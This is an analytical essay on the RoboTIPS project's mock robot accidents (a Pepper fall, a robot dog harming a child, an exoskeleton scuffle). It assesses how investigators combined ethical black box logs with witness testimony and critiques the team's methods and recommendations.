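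The testimony is also only partly real. The neighbour and the paramedic come upon the scene without warning and must rely on their own memory of it. The subject knows the whole story and has to pretend not to. The cleaner and the manager did not live through the weeks before the accident, so they know about the flat mainly from their briefing. If the subject forgets a detail, it may be an acting mistake rather than evidence of how people remember accidents.

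The pause in the fourth part is right, since no experiment of this kind is worth an injury, but it affects the evidence. Unless the team also stops the recorder, the log will include a minute or so in which people who are not part of the story walk in and move the subject. The team does not explain how it deals with this.

The RoboTIPS researchers acknowledge that nobody can repeat such an accident exactly, and reply that this is true of any experiment with real people and real robots. That is fair, but other experimenters usually make up for it by testing many people, whereas RoboTIPS ran each accident only once or twice.

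### The Pepper accident of April and July 2022

The team staged the fall in the care flat twice. RoboTIPS (2025) dates the pilot to 7 April 2022. It took place in the kitchen of the assisted living studio at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with five volunteers from the laboratory. The volunteers were all men, so Rose became Ross. Alex Smith played him and was the only one who knew the whole scenario. The others played the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the homes. The neighbour found Ross injured on the floor beside an overturned chair while Pepper moved around with no obvious purpose.

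Two Oxford researchers, Lars Kunze from robotics and Keri Grieman from computer science, then investigated. Winfield writes that they had no prior knowledge of the circumstances. They could inspect the robot and the scene, read the data from the ethical black box and question all five characters. They divided at least some of the interviews between them. Kunze interviewed the manager, and Grieman interviewed the neighbour and the paramedic. If she interviewed those two together, each could have filled gaps in the other's memory.

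Winfield reports that the pair correctly deduced the robot's role and recommended several operational changes, and that the witnesses were "not always reliable". He does not reveal the role in his post because the team wanted to run the same accident again, and the next volunteers might have read it.

The full version followed on 15 July. Five "non-professional volunteers" acted alongside a Pepper programmed to behave in a set way. One of the two investigators was an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. They too inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the logs. RoboTIPS said they had "correctly deduced" the robot's role and given useful feedback on the recorder.

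The 2020 plan called for a hired actor, a lay neighbour and a healthcare professional, but colleagues from the laboratory replaced them in these runs, at least in April. A roboticist who finds a Pepper wandering around a kitchen will notice things that a lay neighbour would not, so the pilot provides little evidence about lay testimony. It is unclear whether the July volunteers knew anything about robots, because "non-professional" may only mean that they were not actors. The investigators also questioned witnesses in person instead of reading written statements, which was an improvement because they could follow up an answer that did not fit the log.

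The plan had also excluded the project's researchers from the investigation. The July announcement does not name the investigators, but Winfield later thanked Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham for leading all three of the project's simulated investigations. Kunze and Grieman had handled the pilot, so Macrae presumably led the July run. He is an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, and in that respect was an excellent choice, but he had also co-written the 2020 plan and the chapter about Rose, in which disinfectant damages the robot's sensors and it loses its connection.

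The staged accident may have had the same causes, since its cast included a cleaner, who would otherwise have little to contribute to the story. If the causes were the same, Macrae had helped to write a version of the solution, and anyone else could have read it, because the chapter had been public as a preprint since May 2020. Withholding the April findings would not have protected much. The July result would be considerably more impressive if the team had changed the causes, but it has not said whether it did.

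### The missing report

In July 2022 the team said it was drafting a full report on the Pepper accident, to appear "soon" in an open access journal. The report does not seem to have come out. A separate paper on the exoskeleton accident was published in 2024. Macrae gave a talk drawing on all three investigations at the project's closing event that June, according to the programme (RoboTIPS, 2024), but the summary contains no findings about Pepper. The team also presented a poster on findings from its mock accidents at a conference in Paris in February 2025.

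Readers can't check the claim "correctly deduced" without the report. The people who judged the answer correct had also written the scenario, and they have published neither its solution nor the investigators' conclusions. The robot's role could have been anything from knocking over the chair to failing to call for help. It is also unclear how close the investigators had to come for their answer to count as correct, and whether the July pair gave the same explanation as the April pair. Comparing the two pairs' explanations would have been a rare chance to see how far the result depends on who investigates.

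The log is missing too. Winfield and colleagues had listed what a recorder for Pepper should store, but nobody outside the project can tell how much of it the team recorded in 2022, or how often. Pepper was also programmed to misbehave, which may make its log easier to read than one from a robot with a failing sensor.

Most of all, the report could have explained how the investigators used the log and the testimony together. The team had set out to learn, among other things, what role black box data play in an investigation. Winfield credits the April result to close examination of the data alongside the testimony, but gives no example of investigators using the log to correct a statement or testimony to fill a gap. The log alone may have been enough to find the answer, or two careful interviewers might have found it without any log.

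Other papers report a little of what the investigators learned. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues repeat the investigators' warning that witnesses describe social robots in human terms, but do not say whether it came from the Pepper accident.

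## Two further mock accidents: a toy robot dog and a powered exoskeleton

The team's next mock accident concerned a young girl and her robot dog, and involved no physical injury. Investigators examined it on 21 June 2023 at Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute. In RoboTIPS's summary of the scenario, the girl's attachment to the toy became addictive and a source of stress. The causes included a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour.

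RoboTIPS staged only the investigation. It cites ethical and practical reasons for not acting out the accident and the harm to the girl, but does not explain them. The ethical concern was presumably that a realistic staging could distress a child. A stage manager can stop an adult's fall and help him to the floor, but can't stop a child's distress in the same way. The team would have had to let a child grow fond of a toy and then make the toy behave strangely, which would also have taken weeks.

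As a result, the witnesses in the dog case had seen nothing happen and could only draw on their briefing, whereas the neighbour in the Pepper accident had at least found a man on the floor. RoboTIPS does not explain how it produced the recorder's data either. The case could show whether investigators can combine a log with statements, but not how well a family remembers a child's behaviour over several weeks.

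RoboTIPS reports that the investigators used the testimony and the ethical black box to trace the dog's misbehaviour to a virus. Explaining the harm to the girl is harder, because it requires understanding why she had become so dependent on a toy and how much the change in it hurt her. RoboTIPS does not report any findings on either question.

### Why psychological harm is harder to reconstruct than a fall

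*The new ethical challenges of robotics* (Salvini, 2019) pointed out that risk analyses in robotics usually concentrate on physical safety. The RoboTIPS team also considered psychological harms, among which Winfield includes addiction. A risk assessment of a robot teddy bear, published on Robohub, lists psychological hazards in a separate table, with a risk level and countermeasures for each. Designers can make such a list before they sell a toy, but investigators have to work backwards from a child who is already distressed.

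A fall happens at a particular moment, so investigators know which part of the log to read. Attachment builds up gradually, and the recorder may have overwritten the period when it began. The example recorder in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard contains 400 records, which would cover a little over 13 minutes at the suggested rate of one record every two seconds. A real recorder could store far more, but logging a child's speech and play over several months would seriously intrude on her privacy.

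A complete log could show how often the girl spoke to the robot dog and what it replied, but not whether she was enjoying herself or felt unable to stop. To establish that she had changed, investigators would have to ask her parents and teachers what she was like before. They would be recalling a gradual change already knowing how it ended, and the parents might feel guilty for having bought the toy.

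The counterfactual test from why-because analysis is also harder to apply here than in Rose's flat, where investigators could at least test whether a damaged sensor detects a fall. If the girl had not been attached to the toy, the virus would probably have left her with nothing worse than a broken toy. But her attachment was becoming addictive, and nobody can say with much confidence whether or when it would have made her ill without the virus.

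The draft standard allows the recorder to be a software module running alongside the robot's control system, so a virus that had taken over that system might also send the recorder false data or alter its stored records. Investigators would therefore want some evidence from outside the robot, such as a video on a parent's phone.

In some cases the cause lies outside the robot. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) examines the emotional harm to children when a companion robot called Moxie is discontinued, and describes accountability for that harm as contested. A recorder in such a robot might show when it stopped working, but the explanation would be in the company's files.

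The team's February 2025 poster in Paris was about using data recorders to investigate psychological accidents. The team does not seem to have published a full report on the robot dog.

### Witnesses who describe a robot as if it were alive

RoboTIPS also took the dog case as a warning about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it had a mind. The habit affects testimony too. Investigators interviewed for the project told Salvini and colleagues that people compare social robots with people or animals, and might describe one as shy or behaving oddly. In aviation, they said, it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the flight control system "a bit aggressive".

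Such words mix what the witness saw with an explanation of it. The paramedic in Rose's case called her robot's movements aimless, but a robot searching for a connection might also go back and forth between two rooms. An investigator should ask the witness where the robot went, how fast it moved and what it said, and then compare the answers with the log.

The investigator should still keep witnesses' descriptions of the robot in human terms. Salvini and colleagues note that people also act on what they think a robot wants, so a witness might say "I did this because the robot did not want me to". Such a statement is good evidence of why the person acted, though it is poor evidence about the robot's software. A robot dog cannot be angry, but if the girl believed that hers was angry with her, that belief would help explain her distress.

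A witness may not realise that a very lifelike robot is a robot. Salvini and colleagues cite research by Hiroshi Ishiguro in which people who saw an android for about two seconds could not tell that it was a robot, and many witnesses to an accident see no more than that.

### A robot's own account

A robot could also describe the accident. Salvini and colleagues discuss robots that can explain their actions in plain language, such as a delivery robot that explains it slowed down because a pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing. A robot might also answer "what if" questions, which would appeal to investigators applying the counterfactual test.

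The case for building such robots is that some accidents will have no human witnesses. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about an imaginary accident in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, when nobody else is there. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such an event.

A robot cannot testify in court because it is not a legal person, but Salvini and colleagues think a court might accept its account as another way of presenting its stored data. They advise investigators not to take that account at face value. The software may compose an explanation after the event that does not match how the robot reached its decision. Its designers probably meant the explanation to reassure or inform users, not to serve as evidence. They may also have wanted to limit their own liability, as a car maker might by setting a drowsiness alarm to go off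 at the first sign of a tired driver.

People may nevertheless trust the robot's evidence too readily. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied this tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which is called automation bias. A judge who knows that human witnesses forget and lie may assume that a robot does neither. A lawyer can cross-examine a person but needs an expert on the particular system to challenge a robot, and the only available expert may work for the manufacturer being sued. According to Salvini and colleagues, UK common law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless somebody shows otherwise.

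They therefore insist that investigators should always be able to extract the raw data. This matters even when the robot's account agrees with its log. If the robot composed the account from the log, any error in the log will appear in both, so their agreement corroborates neither. The robot's answer to a "what if" question is only a prediction from a model, and investigators would have to test the model before relying on it.

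### The exoskeleton: a scuffle and a fall in a warehouse

After the dog case, RoboTIPS announced a mock accident about bionic prostheses instead of the planned driverless-car case. The team eventually staged an accident with a powered exoskeleton, a robot that a person wears, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 21 February 2024. An exoskeleton stretches the idea of a social robot, though few robots work closer to people.

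The exoskeleton, made by the Bristol company Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg and fits around the upper arms and forearms. Electromyography (EMG) sensors pick up electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, and motors help bend and straighten the elbows. The device can support about 6 kg in addition to the weight of the arms. Tribonix designed it for rehabilitation, but the mock accident is set in a warehouse.

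Winfield and colleagues give the cast as follows:

- Paul, who wears the exoskeleton and is the subject of the accident
- Mike, his co-worker and supervisor
- a second supervisor
- a senior manager
- a paramedic
- an expert representing the manufacturer

Five student volunteers took part. Appolinaire Etoundi, a co-author of the paper, played the expert.

Paul lifts boxes onto high shelves while Mike scans their labels. They argue, then scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of deliberately pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength. Paul denies pushing him and says that Mike was goading him and trying to throw him off balance.

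Mike goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting again before a replacement supervisor arrives. A box falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton is stiff, and removing it takes some time. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

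The investigators, Carl Macrae and Jack Hughes, inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six characters, and then read the log. A microcontroller in the exoskeleton had sent the data over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored 12 values every second.

| Data | Values | Available to the investigators? |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle signals from the left and right biceps and triceps | 4 | No, because of a fault on the day |
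| Decisions to activate the left and right elbow motors | 2 | Unclear |
| Position, torque and temperature of each elbow | 6 | Yes |

The fault was unplanned. Winfield and colleagues say only that the recorder did not capture data from the EMG sensors. Because they group the muscle signals with the motor decisions, the exact loss is unclear, but the investigators lost at least four values and possibly six.

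### Did Paul push Mike?

The investigators could not decide whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no arm movements at the time of the scuffle, so they inferred that Paul might not have pushed him, but they could not be confident without the muscle data.

They were right to be cautious. The log covered only the elbows, and a man can shove someone with his shoulder, or lean into him with his arms already straight, while hardly bending his elbows. A quick push can also begin and end between two readings a second apart. The torque readings might have shown a load on a still elbow, but Winfield and colleagues do not mention them here. The muscle data might not have helped much either, because it would have shown that Paul tensed his arms, which he would also have done to keep his balance.

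The log was better suited to the narrower question of whether the exoskeleton had added to Paul's strength. The logged motor decisions would have shown whether the exoskeleton had directed its motors to do so. If it had not, Mike's claim about "augmented" strength would be wrong even if Paul had pushed him.

It is also odd that a man could be in a scuffle without moving his elbows. The volunteers may have acted out the scuffle very gently, or the investigators may have matched the witnesses' times to the wrong part of the log. The published scenario does not establish who was telling the truth, so there is no correct answer to check the finding against.

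Winfield and colleagues rated the team's confidence in its account of the scuffle as "low". They had rated it "reasonable" in the accepted manuscript on the same evidence, but "low" is the better description.

### What the zeros show

The investigators were highly confident in their account of Paul's fall. They found that the exoskeleton had lost all power while he was lifting a box. Every value in the log went to zero when he fell, which Winfield and colleagues call "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss.

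Later in the same paper, they report a different view from the debriefing, that a record of all zeros could mean either the robot or the recorder had failed. The investigators' conclusion was correct, because the project team had deliberately disconnected the power, but the zeros alone did not justify it.

A zero in the motor temperature readings means that no measurement arrived, because a motor in a laboratory does not cool to zero degrees in a second. A dead battery could cause the missing data, but so could a broken Bluetooth link or a fault on the laptop.

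Testimony makes power loss much more likely. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and the paramedic found it stiff, which a broken data link would not explain. The paramedic is the better witness in this experiment because the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole scenario in advance, as the subject always does in these enactments.

The log is even weaker evidence of when the power failed. For safety, the team cut the power when Paul was not moving a box, so the exoskeleton did not actually fail in the middle of a lift. The investigators must have taken the mid-lift failure from Paul's story or read it into the log. Winfield and colleagues do not say whether the elbow readings just before the zeros were consistent with a lift.

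A "heartbeat", a regular record showing that the robot is powered up and working, was proposed in the debriefing to remove the ambiguity. If the heartbeat continued while the other values were zero, investigators would know that the robot still had power and would look for a fault in the sensors or the recording. But if the heartbeat also stopped, they could not be sure that the robot had lost power, because a broken Bluetooth link would stop it too. A small memory with its own battery inside the exoskeleton would solve that problem. Recording the battery level, for which the draft standard has an optional field, would also help distinguish a battery that ran down from a sudden disconnection.

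### The recommendations and the missing graph

The investigators made four recommendations:

1. Co-workers must always keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer.
2. When a senior manager tells a worker to stop, or to wait for a supervisor, the instruction should be mandatory.
3. The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe system so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
4. An alarm should warn the wearer if the EMG sensors have failed.

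The fail-safe is the most useful of these recommendations, but it is difficult to design because an elbow that goes slack when the power fails may be as likely to drop the box as one that freezes. The second recommendation would have stopped Paul from lifting at that moment, but the box could still have fallen if the power had failed during a supervised lift.

The recommended alarm may address the wrong fault. Winfield and colleagues say that the exoskeleton, which relies on muscle signals to move, was otherwise working normally. This suggests that the sensors worked but the recording failed, in which case the recorder needs an alarm. The accepted manuscript does not include the recommendation.

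The list does not address the paramedic's difficulty in removing the exoskeleton. The wearer normally opens it by voice, which he cannot do when unconscious, so it should have a manual release that a stranger can find. The investigators also did not explain why the power failed. In a real case, they would have to ask whether the scuffle had loosened a cable, which would connect the two accidents.

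A why-because graph would have exposed that gap, because it would have shown "power lost" with no cause beneath it. Winfield and colleagues do not report one, although their 2021 chapter gives reason to expect it. As far as the published work shows, the exoskeleton case therefore did not test that part of the method.

Macrae's double role also limits what the result can show about the rest, because he was testing a method he had helped write. He and Hughes quickly saw that they had two accidents to investigate, just as the chapter had divided Rose's case into two. An investigator who had only read the chapter would have been a better test of whether others can use it.

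### Reading the log

Even with Macrae in charge, the investigators struggled with the data. They told the project team that they had needed an exoskeleton expert, who could also have asked the manufacturer detailed questions. The staging procedure makes such knowledge optional, on the grounds that all accident investigations have the same aims and process. The lead investigator may not need it, but somebody on the team has to understand the machine, a point already made in the 2021 chapter.

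The investigators also asked for a tool to plot the values over time or replay them as an animation. Either would be much easier to understand than a table of numbers. But with only one reading a second, the software would have to estimate the movement between readings, and a viewer might mistake a smooth, estimated arm movement for a recorded one. The tool should mark which positions come from the log.

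The investigators later thought that they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask more specific questions. For example, if they had already seen the zeros, they could have asked the manufacturer's representative what the recorder stores when it receives no data.

They also saw a risk in starting with the log, because data can be persuasive even when incomplete. An investigator who had read that Paul's arms did not move might have doubted Mike before interviewing him. Investigators could get the benefit of both orders by letting each witness give a full account first, then reading the log, and then interviewing the witnesses again about any discrepancies. If there are two investigators, one could also read the log while the other takes the first statements without knowing what it contains.
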